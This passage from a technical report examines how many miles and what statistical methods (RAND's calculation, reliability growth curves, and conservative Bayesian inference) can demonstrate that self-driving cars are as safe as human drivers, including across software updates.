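All these distances assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same, that the tester knows the death rate for human drivers, and that miles and deaths are the only evidence about the car.

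*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the journal version of the RAND study, specifies that if 10% of human miles are in snow, then 10% of the test miles must be too. Developers in a hurry have a reason to depart from this mix, because miles accumulate fastest on motorways, as an article on the website Driverless Future notes. According to the article, interstates accounted for about a quarter of American mileage in 2015 but only about 12% of fatal crashes, so the death rate there was roughly half the national one. A fleet that drove only on interstates, exactly as well as human drivers do, would pass the 275-million-mile test about 24% of the time instead of 5%. The article suggests measuring exposure by driving time or by the number of junctions crossed, either of which would give easy motorway miles less weight.

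The miles needed depend on which human death rate is the benchmark. So many people die on American roads each year that chance alone makes the national rate uncertain by only about half a per cent, but rates differ widely between states. At NHTSA's estimates for early 2026, a fleet would need 187 million miles without a death to show that it matched Mississippi's rate and 637 million to match Minnesota's. Kalra and Paddock point out that the national rate also changes over time, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that leaving motorcycles out of the benchmark would lower it and lengthen the test.

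Koopman (2025), in the same mailing-list thread, warned that companies have an incentive to cherry-pick comparisons, for example by comparing their cars' low-risk driving with human averages that include high-risk conditions. Koopman and Widen put the difficulty of building a like-for-like human baseline first in their list of problems with using "safer than a human driver" as a standard.

Driverless Future argues that the RAND figures are misleading, but some of its corrections make the test longer. It rightly objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because deaths in the same crash are not independent events. Fatal crashes are rarer than deaths, so counting them raises the required distance, to 291 million miles on the 2015 figures. The article also argues that no society would accept self-driving cars that crash as often as average human drivers. If so, the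 benchmark crash rate should be lower, and halving it doubles the distance.

The best objection to waiting for data on deaths is that a car much better than human drivers at avoiding minor and injury crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made a similar argument soon after the RAND report appeared. Because seat belts and airbags will still prevent many crashes from being fatal, the crash rate may be the measure that matters, and about a million miles would be enough to test it. A fleet of 100 cars could drive that far in a year if each car covered 10,000 miles.

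How many miles this saves depends on the ratio of deaths to injuries. A fleet with a fifth of the human injury rate would match the human death rate only if its injuries were five times as likely to be fatal as those in human-driven crashes. That seems unlikely, but it is possible for a cautious car that rarely has minor crashes but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at speed. Estimating the fleet's own ratio would again require data on deaths.

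Strigini thought it unrealistic to judge a vehicle on mileage alone, because nobody would develop one without taking many precautions that justify some confidence before it drives anywhere. Bayesian methods can take this prior evidence into account, but the result then depends heavily on how much confidence the evidence deserves.

Even so, Strigini defended the RAND calculation because its assumptions of constancy, though normally wrong, describe the best possible case for the developer. A claim that fails in that case is certainly too optimistic. Ladkin (2025), another member of the list, also thought the arithmetic still held, and noted only the omission of aerospace research that had reached the same conclusion almost 25 years earlier. Both are right about a company with a few million miles, but for one with hundreds of millions, the argument depends on whether all those miles count as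 evidence.

### Whether one version's miles count for the next

Chambers (2025) takes the strictest view, arguing in a mailing-list post that a change to one line of code, or to one parameter in a neural network, invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. The post's example was an internet outage in July 2019, when a single bad firewall rule at the company Cloudflare took down much of the web. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on a safety architecture for self-driving cars, takes the same position on accident statistics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that demonstrating its target of one death per billion hours of driving would take about 30 billion miles of data, and as much again after any change to the planning software.

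Updates can do harm. In October 2021 Tesla released a new version of its Full Self-Driving software, which assists a supervising human driver, and learned the next morning that the update had changed the cars' behaviour in ways its engineers had not intended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's handling of braking bug in public self-driving test raises alarms* (2021).

At the other extreme, a company could add up every version's miles. The Poisson formula shows what this would prove. If version 1 drives n₁ miles at rate r₁, version 2 drives n₂ miles at rate r₂, and so on, the chance of no deaths is

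e^(−(r₁n₁ + r₂n₂ + …))

A clean run of 275 million miles therefore shows that the average death rate across the versions, weighted by miles, is below the human rate. It is much weaker evidence about the current version. Suppose older versions drove 265 million of those miles and the current version drove 10 million. If the current version were ten times as deadly as human drivers, it would have had a 34% chance of driving its 10 million miles without a death.

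Even a large fleet may not drive enough miles on one software version to prove that version as safe as human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counted 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, which listed three software versions, and estimated that the fleet drove about 116 million miles in that period. If the three versions shared the miles equally, each drove about 39 million. A fleet with the human death rate would have a 66% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

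Adding up the miles driven by successive versions is safe if each version is at least as good as the one before, because the current rate is then no higher than the average. Zhao and colleagues calculated the effect of doubt about this. They began with a version A whose engineers were 90% confident, before any road testing, that it was at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Under the least favourable assumptions consistent with that belief, 69 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases version B.

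| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles B must drive without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If there is a one in a hundred chance that the update did harm, version B needs 19 million miles. If the chance is one in five, B needs more than twice as many miles as version A needed from scratch. B can need more than A because A started with a 90% chance of being excellent, while the evidence that B is equally good is only indirect. When B might be worse than A, the least favourable case is that A is excellent and B just misses the human standard. A's clean miles cannot rule this case out. Beyond a certain point, more of them increase the distance B has to drive, because they suggest that A was excellent and so make this case more plausible.

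*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) removes this effect with a stronger assumption, that the engineers are equally confident in the improvement however safe A turns out to be. One way to justify this is to leave A unchanged and add an independent monitor that can only step in to make the car safe, so that B fails only in situations where A would have failed too. More miles on A then always help, but with no miles on B, the guaranteed confidence in B can only approach the engineers' confidence in the update. For example, a company 90% sure that an update did no harm could never reach 95% confidence in the updated car from miles on the old version alone.

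A retrained neural network is a harder case than an added monitor, because it may fail in situations that the old network handled. The risk also accumulates over repeated updates. If a company released an update every week, and each had an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of the year's 52 updates made the system worse would be 59%. Later improvements might outweigh the harm, but the company would have to show that they had.

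The same mathematics applies when driving conditions change but the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises current practice for either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In its example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive in summer, when assessors are 90% confident that conditions are no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario is worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. The example concerns failure rates around one in a thousand scenarios, far above any death rate, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

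### Freezing the design or fixing it

Testing a fixed design conflicts with improving it, because each update changes the design being tested. RAND's fleet would need 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles, by which time the software would be too old to sell. Koopman suggested that updates may come weekly. To finish the test within a week, a company would need about 65,000 cars driving around the clock.

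A long freeze would also be hard to defend. If engineers find a dangerous fault halfway through, they must either leave it in the cars or correct it and, on the strict view, start counting again from zero. The formulas for one or two deaths likewise assume that the company leaves the cause of each death in place. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that blames a death on bad luck and asks to go on testing the same car, but few regulators would accept that if the cause were known. Driverless Future counts the ability to correct every car at once, or to ground the whole fleet, as a safety advantage that the constant-rate calculation leaves out. Kalra and Paddock's journal article, by contrast, argues that a vehicle that changes during testing may need still more miles.

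Growth models don't require a fixed design, which is why Merkel proposed them, but the latest update may have broken the trend they rely on. Zhao and colleagues say that relying on the trend for safety would require a sound argument that every update makes the car more reliable. They consider such an argument "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". Simulation tests before each release might support one.

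Some companies already judge releases without first driving enough miles to prove safety. Zoox, which has driven three million miles, adds up the predicted risks from its driving software, vehicles and fleet operations and uses the total to decide whether to release software, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Human drivers would cause about 0.03 deaths on average over that distance, so Zoox has driven too few miles to check its prediction against actual deaths.

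A growth model has the same difficulty with deaths. If a fleet has never killed anyone, the formula for β̂ becomes zero divided by zero. The developer has to fit the curve to more common events and find a way to infer the death rate from them.

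## Extending a growth curve to the human fatality rate

A developer that has fitted a growth curve to frequent failures can argue that the curve, extended over enough miles, drops below the fatality rate of human drivers. This argument requires two extrapolations, one from failures to deaths and one from the miles a fleet has driven to miles it has not.

### Demonstrated, extrapolated and projected reliability

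The Department of Defense handbook separates three estimates that a programme manager could easily confuse:

- *Demonstrated reliability*, the estimate for the configuration under test, gives credit for fixes that engineers have already installed, but not for fixes they plan to install. For the two prototypes in the 300-hour example it was an MTBF of 15.5 hours.
- *Extrapolated reliability* comes from extending the curve past the data. If the same prototypes ran for 3,000 hours, the curve would give an MTBF of about 30 hours. Besides steady test conditions and effort, this assumes that engineers are not saving up a large group of fixes.
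- *Projected reliability* combines the results so far with engineers' judgement about what comes next. The Crow Extended calculation, which raised an MTBF from 7.7 to 10.8 hours, was a projection, because it depended on opinions about how well 16 delayed fixes would work. The handbook recommends projections for programmes in difficulty, since managers can use them to compare remedies.

Only the demonstrated figure describes a car that has been tested. A company might demonstrate one disengagement per 10,000 miles, but its claim that the cars will match human drivers after another 50 billion miles would be an extrapolation.

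### How the miles multiply

Under the Crow-AMSAA model, the failure intensity is proportional to t^(−α). To cut it k-fold, a programme must therefore multiply its total miles by k^(1/α):

t₂ = t₁ × k^(1/α)

Halving the failure rate takes four times the miles when α is 0.5 and ten times when α is 0.3.

Consider a car that fails once every 10,000 miles after 1 million miles of testing. The human rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles is about 9,100 times lower. If every one of the car's failures would kill somebody without a safety driver, the failure rate itself has to fall that far:

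| Growth rate α | Total miles | Time for all American traffic to drive them | Failures on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 × 10^10 | 11 days | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 8 × 10^13 | 28 years | 1.8 million |
| 0.3 | 2 × 10^19 | 5 million years | 250 billion |

The third column assumes American traffic of 3 trillion miles a year. The last column comes from the MTBF formula, which gives t/(βm) expected failures by the time the MTBF reaches m.

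Past programmes give little reason to expect an α of 0.8. For systems tested by time or distance, the handbook reports growth rates from 0.23 to 0.53, with a mean of 0.34, and rejects Duane's suggestion that engineers could always assume 0.5. At 0.53, the car would need 29 trillion miles to reach the human death rate. The line through Waymo's first two disengagement totals had an α of 0.66, higher than any rate in the handbook's range. If extended, that line reaches the human death rate after about 1.8 trillion miles, about 6,500 times the rider-only distance that Waymo had reported by June 2026.

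Matching the average human driver may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues mention engineering goals of a hundred or a thousand times better. With α at 0.5, reaching those goals would take 10,000 or 1 million times the distance needed to match the average driver.

### Five assumptions

To turn such a calculation into a claim about safety, a developer has to assume that:

1. deaths fall along the same curve as the failures it counts;
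2. the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data;
3. the growth rate persists;
4. the data determine β closely enough;
5. the vehicle at the end of the curve is the one that goes into service.

### From failures to deaths

Most failures would not kill anyone, which helps the developer. If one failure in 1,000 would be fatal without a safety driver, the car matches the human death rate once it fails only once every 91,000 miles. For the same car, the total distances are:

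| Share of failures that would be fatal | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89 billion miles | 83 trillion | 2 × 10^19 |
| 1 in 100 | 280 million | 8.3 billion | 3.4 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 million | 83 million | 1.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | already matched | already matched | already matched |

The share of disengagements that would have been fatal therefore matters at least as much as the growth rate. If that share is one in 1,000 and α is 0.5, the car needs another 82 million miles to match the human fatality rate, but if it is one in 10,000, the car is already slightly safer than human drivers. The disengagement record does not show which share is right, because the safety driver stepped in each time and no one saw what would have happened otherwise.

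Simulation could supply some of the missing evidence. Merkel notes that Waymo simulates variations of real road events, and engineers could use similar tools to replay each disengagement without the takeover and count the collisions. They would then have to estimate how many of those collisions would be fatal, which depends on speed, who is in the way and how other drivers react. A tenfold error in the estimated fatal share changes the required distance by a factor of 10^(1/α), or 100 when α is 0.5.

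The share also has to stay the same as the car improves. Suppose the overall failure rate declines with an α of 0.5, but the rate of fatal failures, which are rarer and harder to reproduce, declines with an α of 0.3. Between 1 million and 100 million miles, the overall rate falls to 10% of its starting value and the fatal rate to 25%. A developer who assumed a constant share would estimate the fatal rate at 40% of its true value.

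A curve fitted to all failures could instead overestimate the future death rate. Engineers presumably work hardest on the most dangerous faults, and if they succeed, the death rate falls faster than the overall failure rate. A developer could look for evidence of this by grading failures by severity and fitting a separate curve to each grade. The most severe grades have the fewest failures, though, so their curves would be the least certain.

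### Far beyond the data

The car in the first table needs a 9,100-fold improvement, and military programmes rarely use a growth curve to project so large a gain. Historical estimates in the Department of Defense handbook put the initial MTBF at 30% of the mature MTBF on average, with a range from 15% to 47%, so development testing made those systems between two and seven times as reliable.

Over so large a range, the choice between the power law and other growth models can change the distance needed to reach the human rate by a factor of thousands. If both curves give one failure per 10,000 miles at 1 million miles, a Musa-Okumoto curve already in its long-run decline reaches the human rate after about 9 billion miles, while a power law with an α of 0.5 takes 83 trillion. A curve with a floor may never reach it. If engineers cannot remove the causes of 1% of the car's present failures, the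 car will always fail more than once per million miles, which is 91 times the human death rate.

The developer can avoid trusting any one curve shape in advance by checking several models against each new failure, as Zhao and colleagues did. Littlewood and Strigini thought this approach had largely solved the problem of choosing a model for modest reliability targets. But each check supports a model only as far as the fleet has driven. Checking the curve all the way to the human fatality rate would require driving the whole distance, which would make the extrapolation unnecessary. Merkel recommends growth models but concedes that the Californian records do not cover a full development cycle, so they cannot show whether the forecasts hold at the reliability that commercial service requires.

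### Keeping up the pace

The rule also assumes a constant growth rate. Suppose α is 0.5 for the first 10 million miles and 0.3 afterwards. The total distance needed rises from 83 trillion miles to 3.4 × 10^18 miles, about 40,000 times as far. If α instead rises to 0.8 after 10 million miles, the total falls to 210 billion miles.

Better simulation and more capable neural networks might speed up learning, but Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs stop improving after a long history of fixes, because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. In their view, a long series of small improvements can make a conventional machine trustworthy if each version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record. That works when engineers understand how the parts interact, as they may with a bracket or a pump. Strengthening one part of a structure can still shift the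 load to another part that was never meant to bear it, and Littlewood and Strigini think such surprises are more likely in software.

Extrapolating a growth curve requires a reason to expect steady progress as well as a record of it. A company could cite the number of engineers it employs or the amount of simulation it plans, but no formula converts either into a value of α.

### The error in β

Even if the curve had exactly the right shape and the growth rate never changed, the developer would still have to estimate that rate from a limited number of failures. The 300-hour example had 27 failures and a 90% interval for β of 0.51 to 0.96, so α lay between about 0.04 and 0.49. For a mere tenfold cut in the failure rate:

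- at the upper end of the interval for α, the prototypes need about 100 times the testing, or 31,000 hours;
- at the best estimate, 0.284, they need about 3,300 times, or a million hours;
- at the lower end, they need more than 10^23 times, which nobody could ever complete.

The data are compatible with all three.

A car programme collects more failures. With an α of 0.5, the car in the first table would have failed about 200 times in its first million miles, which gives a 95% interval for α of roughly 0.43 to 0.57. That is fairly precise by engineering standards, but the distance needed to reach the human death rate would still range from 10 trillion to 1,800 trillion miles, even assuming the curve has the right shape.

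More failures would narrow the range, and a company with thousands of disengagements could estimate its past growth rate closely. But to collect failures quickly, it would have to count minor events, which are weaker evidence about deaths. A precise estimate of the growth rate for hard braking is of little use for predicting deaths if fatal failures follow a different curve.

### The vehicle at the end of the curve

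An extrapolated fatality rate applies to a vehicle that does not exist yet. By the time the fleet has driven billions of miles, the company will have replaced the software many times and probably the sensors and the car as well. The extrapolation holds only if none of these changes breaks the trend, and Waymo's new vehicle series did break it in 2021.

According to the Department of Defense handbook, military programmes usually demonstrate that they meet a requirement by fixing the design and testing it, typically at 80% confidence. The best support for relying on growth data alone is the handbook's statement that these data might supplement the final test, or even replace it, if development testing reasonably reproduces the stresses of real missions. A programme with an MTBF of tens of hours can do this because it has many failures at the reliability it wants to demonstrate, but a car company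 would need many deaths to do the same for its fatality rate.

A final test also raises the growth target because, according to the handbook, a system often needs an MTBF considerably higher than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. To have an 80% chance of passing a test that allows no deaths in about 275 million miles, a fleet needs a death rate about one-thirteenth of the human rate. With an α of 0.5, reaching that rate takes 180 times as many miles as reaching the human rate. A test that allows 12 deaths in 1.78 billion miles is a better trade-off, because a fleet twice as safe as human drivers passes it 82% of the time. Becoming twice as safe takes only four times as many growth miles as reaching the human rate, though the final test is 1.5 billion miles longer.

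### Perrone's timelines

At least one paper has carried a Crow-AMSAA curve down to the human death rate. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, estimated when eight kinds of driverless vehicle would be ready for wide use. Paul Perrone is the founder and chief executive of Perrone Robotics. In this report's notation, the paper's formula for the death rate after t miles is

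death rate = A × t^(−α) × s

where A is a constant for the starting failure rate, equal to λβ in the Crow-AMSAA model, and s is a severity factor, the average number of deaths in a failure that kills anyone. Setting the death rate to a target ρ* and solving for t gives

t ≥ (As / ρ*)^(1/α)

In Perrone's first example, A is 0.01, s is 2 and the target is one death per 100 million miles, so the number in brackets is 2 million. The distance is then 4 × 10^12 miles if α is 0.5 and about 10^21 miles if α is 0.3.

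The severity factor applies only to fatal failures, and the formula has no term for the share of failures that are fatal. A therefore has to be the starting rate of fatal failures, but 0.01 is far too high for that. With an α of 0.5, it implies 20 fatal failures in the first million miles, a distance over which ordinary American traffic would cause about 0.01 deaths. If A instead includes failures of every kind, the formula treats all of them as fatal and greatly overstates the distance.

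Perrone assumed these inputs and did not fit them to test data. The paper says as much, and advises companies to calibrate A against their own early results. For the timelines, Perrone set A to 0.0001 and α to 0.4 for every kind of vehicle, and assumed that a programme would cover a billion real and simulated miles a year. A private car, with s at 1, then needs 10 billion miles, or ten years. The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of α:

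| α | Miles for a private car | Years at a billion miles a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 million | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 10 billion | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 × 10^13 | 21,500 |

The severity factor has a similar effect. Perrone gave highway lorries a factor of 5, which multiplies the miles by 56. Even after an allowance for simpler roads, lorries would not be ready until 2253. Robotaxis, with a factor of 2, would be ready in 2081, after 57 years, 51 of them spent on growth testing. Perrone acknowledges that such results may mean the model is too conservative.

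After engineers have finished their fixes, Perrone's timeline adds a separate test of the frozen design, with no failures allowed, rather than treating the end of the curve as proof of safety. The target is 7.1 deaths per billion miles, half of Perrone's figure for human drivers. With 95% confidence and a safety factor of 2, the test requires 844 million miles.

The derivation of that test contains two errors that cancel each other. It first requires the chance of a clean run at the target rate to be at least 95%, but a test meant to catch bad vehicles needs that chance to be at most 5%. It then replaces ln(C) with ln(1 − C) "for convenience", although the two differ by a factor of 58 when C is 0.95. The final formula is the standard one for a fixed design, multiplied by the safety factor, so the 844 million miles are correct for Perrone's inputs, provided the test uses real miles or equally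 good simulated ones.

### The limits that engineers found in 1993

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades earlier. Authorities wanted critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They objected to using growth models for more than modest targets because testing brings diminishing returns. In their command and control system, the total running time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. They did not blame the models, because a failure record contains limited information and better mathematics cannot add to it.

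A long run without failures would not solve the problem. They showed that, for an observer with no other knowledge of a system, t hours of perfect operation give only an even chance of another t hours without a failure. Confidence in a median time to failure of a billion hours would take a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine. A development method's past success is also weak evidence by itself. If the method has succeeded in all of n past projects, the same reasoning puts the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five.

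In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a growth programme would take to reach aviation standards. The two NASA engineers used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 as programmers removed bugs. Their calculation for this program went as follows:

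1. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability against the number of bugs removed. As in the Musa-Okumoto model, each fix then cuts the failure rate by a constant proportion, here about three-quarters.
2. Convert the requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, into a rate per input. At ten inputs a second, it is 2.8 × 10^(−15).
3. Extend the line to that rate. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs.
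4. Calculate how long the 23rd bug would take to appear. At one test every tenth of a second, it would take 340,000 years on average.

For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that the line continues perfectly beyond the data and that every fix works. Even for a slow system that takes one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than real time, the wait was 19 to 66 years.

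Butler and Finelli also examined redundancy, the usual way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails independently with probability p, the chance that the system fails is about 3p². With p at one in a million, that is three in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Proving that such coincidences are rare enough takes as much testing as proving that the whole system is reliable enough. In a car with two driving systems, for example, fog might make both fail at once.

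They concluded that a model's success at moderate failure rates gives little reason to trust it at very low ones, where a model that had done worse might do better. Experiments can show that a model is bad, but they cannot confirm that it is good at rates where nobody can observe failures.

Their argument applies less strongly to cars than to aircraft. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the American death rate is one death in about 3 million hours of driving. That is about 330 times less demanding than the aviation requirement, and it falls just inside the range that Butler and Finelli called moderate. They also thought that tests would rarely include more than ten flight systems because of the cost, whereas a robotaxi company can run thousands of cars. A large fleet can therefore observe its own death rate in service, unless it aims to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, but a test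 fleet with a few million miles can't.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the message of their earlier paper. Cheaper computers had made far longer simulated tests possible, but that shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the program that judges each answer. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a numerical limit on what engineers could validate, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. If regulators let a system into service before anyone can show that it meets its target, Littlewood and Strigini wanted them to treat the decision openly as a political one about acceptable risk.

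### Planning and red flags

Growth curves are much more useful over short distances, where the team can check the forecast within a few months of testing. Merkel points out that the major car programmes have cost more than a billion dollars each, and their managers need to know whether further testing is worth the money. Suppose the car that fails once every 10,000 miles after 1 million miles must improve to one failure every 30,000 miles. It needs 8 million more miles if α is 0.5 and 38 million more if α is 0.3. The range is wide but still narrow enough to budget for, and the team will learn which value of α is closer long before spending the money.

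Managers can also compare test results with the planned curve. The Department of Defense handbook describes a test planned to reach an MTBF of 70 hours after 1,875 hours of testing, with an α of 0.25, which implies an MTBF of 60 hours at the 1,000-hour milestone. In 2,500 simulated tests that follow this plan, a fifth give an MTBF estimate below about 46 hours at that milestone. If the real estimate is 46 hours or lower, managers get a warning while they still have time to add engineers, change suppliers or test more components separately.

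A fifth of programmes that are exactly on course would fall below the threshold, so the handbook overstates the case when it calls such a result strong evidence that the programme is off course. A false alarm leads only to a review, so a loose threshold makes sense for management. A safety case would need a much stricter one, because the serious mistake there is to accept a dangerous vehicle.

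## Combining road miles with earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics can use evidence from simulation, track driving and design reviews, which the fixed-design test leaves out. Engineers start with a belief about the failure rate based on this earlier evidence, then revise it as the car accumulates road miles.

### Revising a belief

Suppose engineers know that a new car fails either once in 100,000 miles or once in 10,000, and consider the two equally likely. This starting belief is the *prior*. The car then drives 20,000 miles without failing. The better car would do that with probability e^(−0.2), or 0.819, and the worse one with probability e^(−2), or 0.135. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior probability by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to 1:

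0.5 × 0.819 / (0.5 × 0.819 + 0.5 × 0.135) = 0.86

The engineers are now 86% sure that they have the better car. If they had started out 10% sure, the same miles would leave them 40% sure, and if they had started at 90%, they would now be at 98%.

The prior matters even more for deaths, because a test fleet usually has none to report. Engineers normally express their prior belief as a probability distribution over all possible death rates, and statisticians have standard distributions for this. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death, the same as in RAND's calculation. With the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near zero, it needs about 176 million. The choice between these two supposedly neutral priors changes the requirement by almost 100 million miles.

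Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed ways of shortening road tests and concluded that using Bayesian statistics does not alone justify a shorter test. They recommended the flat prior until the industry has an accepted method for turning engineering knowledge into a prior.

### The worst prior that fits

*Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids the choice of shape. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for only three inputs:

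- ε, the engineering goal. In their example it is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles.
- q, the assessor's confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets the goal.
- f, a floor below which the rate cannot fall, because a tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is. They set it at one death in 10^15 miles.

Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence that the death rate is below a required limit r, here the human rate. For a record with no deaths, Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst prior has just two points. With probability q the car only just meets the goal, and with probability 1 − q it only just misses the human standard. A car that narrowly misses is the hardest kind to expose, since it has the best chance of a clean run. After n miles without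 a death, the assessor's confidence is at least

q e^(−εn) / [q e^(−εn) + (1 − q) e^(−rn)]

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for the distance gives

n = ln[ C(1 − q) / ((1 − C)q) ] / (r − ε)

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
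| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

The method requires fewer road miles than RAND's 275 million only if the assessor starts with about even odds or better that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no road test, so the result depends heavily on the basis for that confidence.

The required distance also depends on the goal. If the assessor is 90% confident only that the car is twice as safe as human drivers, the distance rises from 69 million miles to 137 million. It grows without limit as the claim approaches the goal, and no mileage can support a claim stricter than the goal.

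The worst prior also depends on whether the assessor wants the expected death rate or confidence that the rate is below a limit. Zhao and colleagues showed that using the prior for one question to answer the other gives results that are too optimistic.

### After a death

If the fleet has caused k deaths, the formula also multiplies each point's probability by its rate to the power k, and the worst position for the good car moves from the goal to the floor. A car that kills once in 10^15 miles would almost never have a death on its record, so a single death is strong evidence that the assessor has the bad car.

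At 90% prior confidence, one death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The standard test that allows one death requires 435 million. Much of the increase comes from the floor assumed for the death rate. If the floor were one death in 10^12 miles, the required distance would be about 920 million miles.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires an unreasonable number of miles when a fleet has had many deaths. Zhao and colleagues consider what it would take to show that a fleet with 43 deaths is 20% safer than human drivers. RAND's calculation requires 5 billion miles, while conservative Bayesian inference requires 79 billion. Forty-three deaths in 79 billion miles is a twentieth of the human rate, and ordinary statistical methods would show that such a fleet is safer long before then. Zhao and colleagues defend the gap as in the interest of public safety,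 but it comes from a prior in which the car is either almost perfect or worse than the claim. An assessor could narrow the gap by justifying a further belief about the rates between those two extremes.

The formula also assumes that the outcomes of different miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to tests where one failure makes the next more or less likely. The assessor then has to state how confident they are in each kind of dependence.

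### Carrying evidence over to a new version

The same approach produced the 19 million and 170 million miles that a new version B must drive if engineers are 99% or 80% sure that it is no worse than version A. Call that confidence φ. The worst prior now has three points:

- with probability 1 − φ, A is at the floor and B just misses the human standard;
- with probability 1 − q, both just miss it;
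- with probability φ + q − 1, both just meet the goal.

If φ is no greater than 1 − q, the last probability is zero and no clean mileage gives any confidence in B.

Even with 80% confidence in the update (φ = 80%), B needs about 100 million fewer miles than RAND's figure. At 99%, B needs almost no new miles, and would need none if A had driven about 93 million clean miles instead of 69 million. But at 80%, B still needs about 160 million miles however far A drives. B can avoid driving new miles only if φ is above roughly 96%.

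*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars, requires the test miles to come from the software version the claim covers, so it does not allow this saving.

A growth curve is weak evidence for a φ of 99%, because the latest update may have broken the trend. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for confidence in a method after n successes in a row, (n + 1)/(n + 2), reaches 99% when n is 98. A company that updates weekly would release 98 versions in under two years, but it would also have to know that none of them did harm, and each version drives too few miles to show that. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the evidence from accelerated simulation and regression tests instead.

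### Expanding a fleet in steps

A company deciding whether to add 50 cars next month needs to know how likely the enlarged fleet is to get through the next few months without a serious accident. It doesn't need to know the death rate to within a hundred-millionth. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) proposed a way to calculate this likelihood, so that each period of safe operation justifies more driving in the next.

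The assessor states one number, the probability P that the vehicle has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has one, its failure rate is unknown, and the method again takes the worst case. Let u be the chance that a faulty vehicle would have had a clean record so far. The chance of a mishap during the next m times as much operation is then

(1 − P)(u − u^(m+1)) / [P + (1 − P)u]

and the method uses the u that makes this largest. With P at 0.9 and m at 5, the worst u is about 0.7, a fault mild enough to have stayed hidden so far but likely to appear soon. The risk of a mishap is 6%. The paper calls the distance a fleet can go before the risk passes an agreed level its *confidence horizon*.

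A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster in calendar time. If production adds vehicles at a constant rate, m times as much operation takes only √(m + 1) − 1 times as long as production has already lasted. For 95% confidence of no mishap:

| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further time for a steadily growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
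|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 88% | 2 | 0.73 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years without a mishap and then adds ten a month. Its horizon drops from ten years to ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues think such high confidence in a faultless design is plausible for vehicles in mines or factories, where a simple monitor can stop the vehicle if anything is in the way, but they don't expect it for cars on public roads. For these cars they offer an approximation that holds only for roughly the first million kilometres of testing, when even a car about as dangerous as a human driver would be very unlikely to kill anyone.

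The calculation also assumes that the vehicle doesn't change. A single mishap reduces the confidence to zero, which is reasonable early on but not later. A fleet that exactly meets a target of one death per 100 million miles has a 10% chance of a death in its first 10 million miles and a 50% chance by 70 million. The method therefore suits the decision to go from ten cars to a hundred, but not a claim about deaths per mile over the life of the fleet.

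### Rates that change with the road

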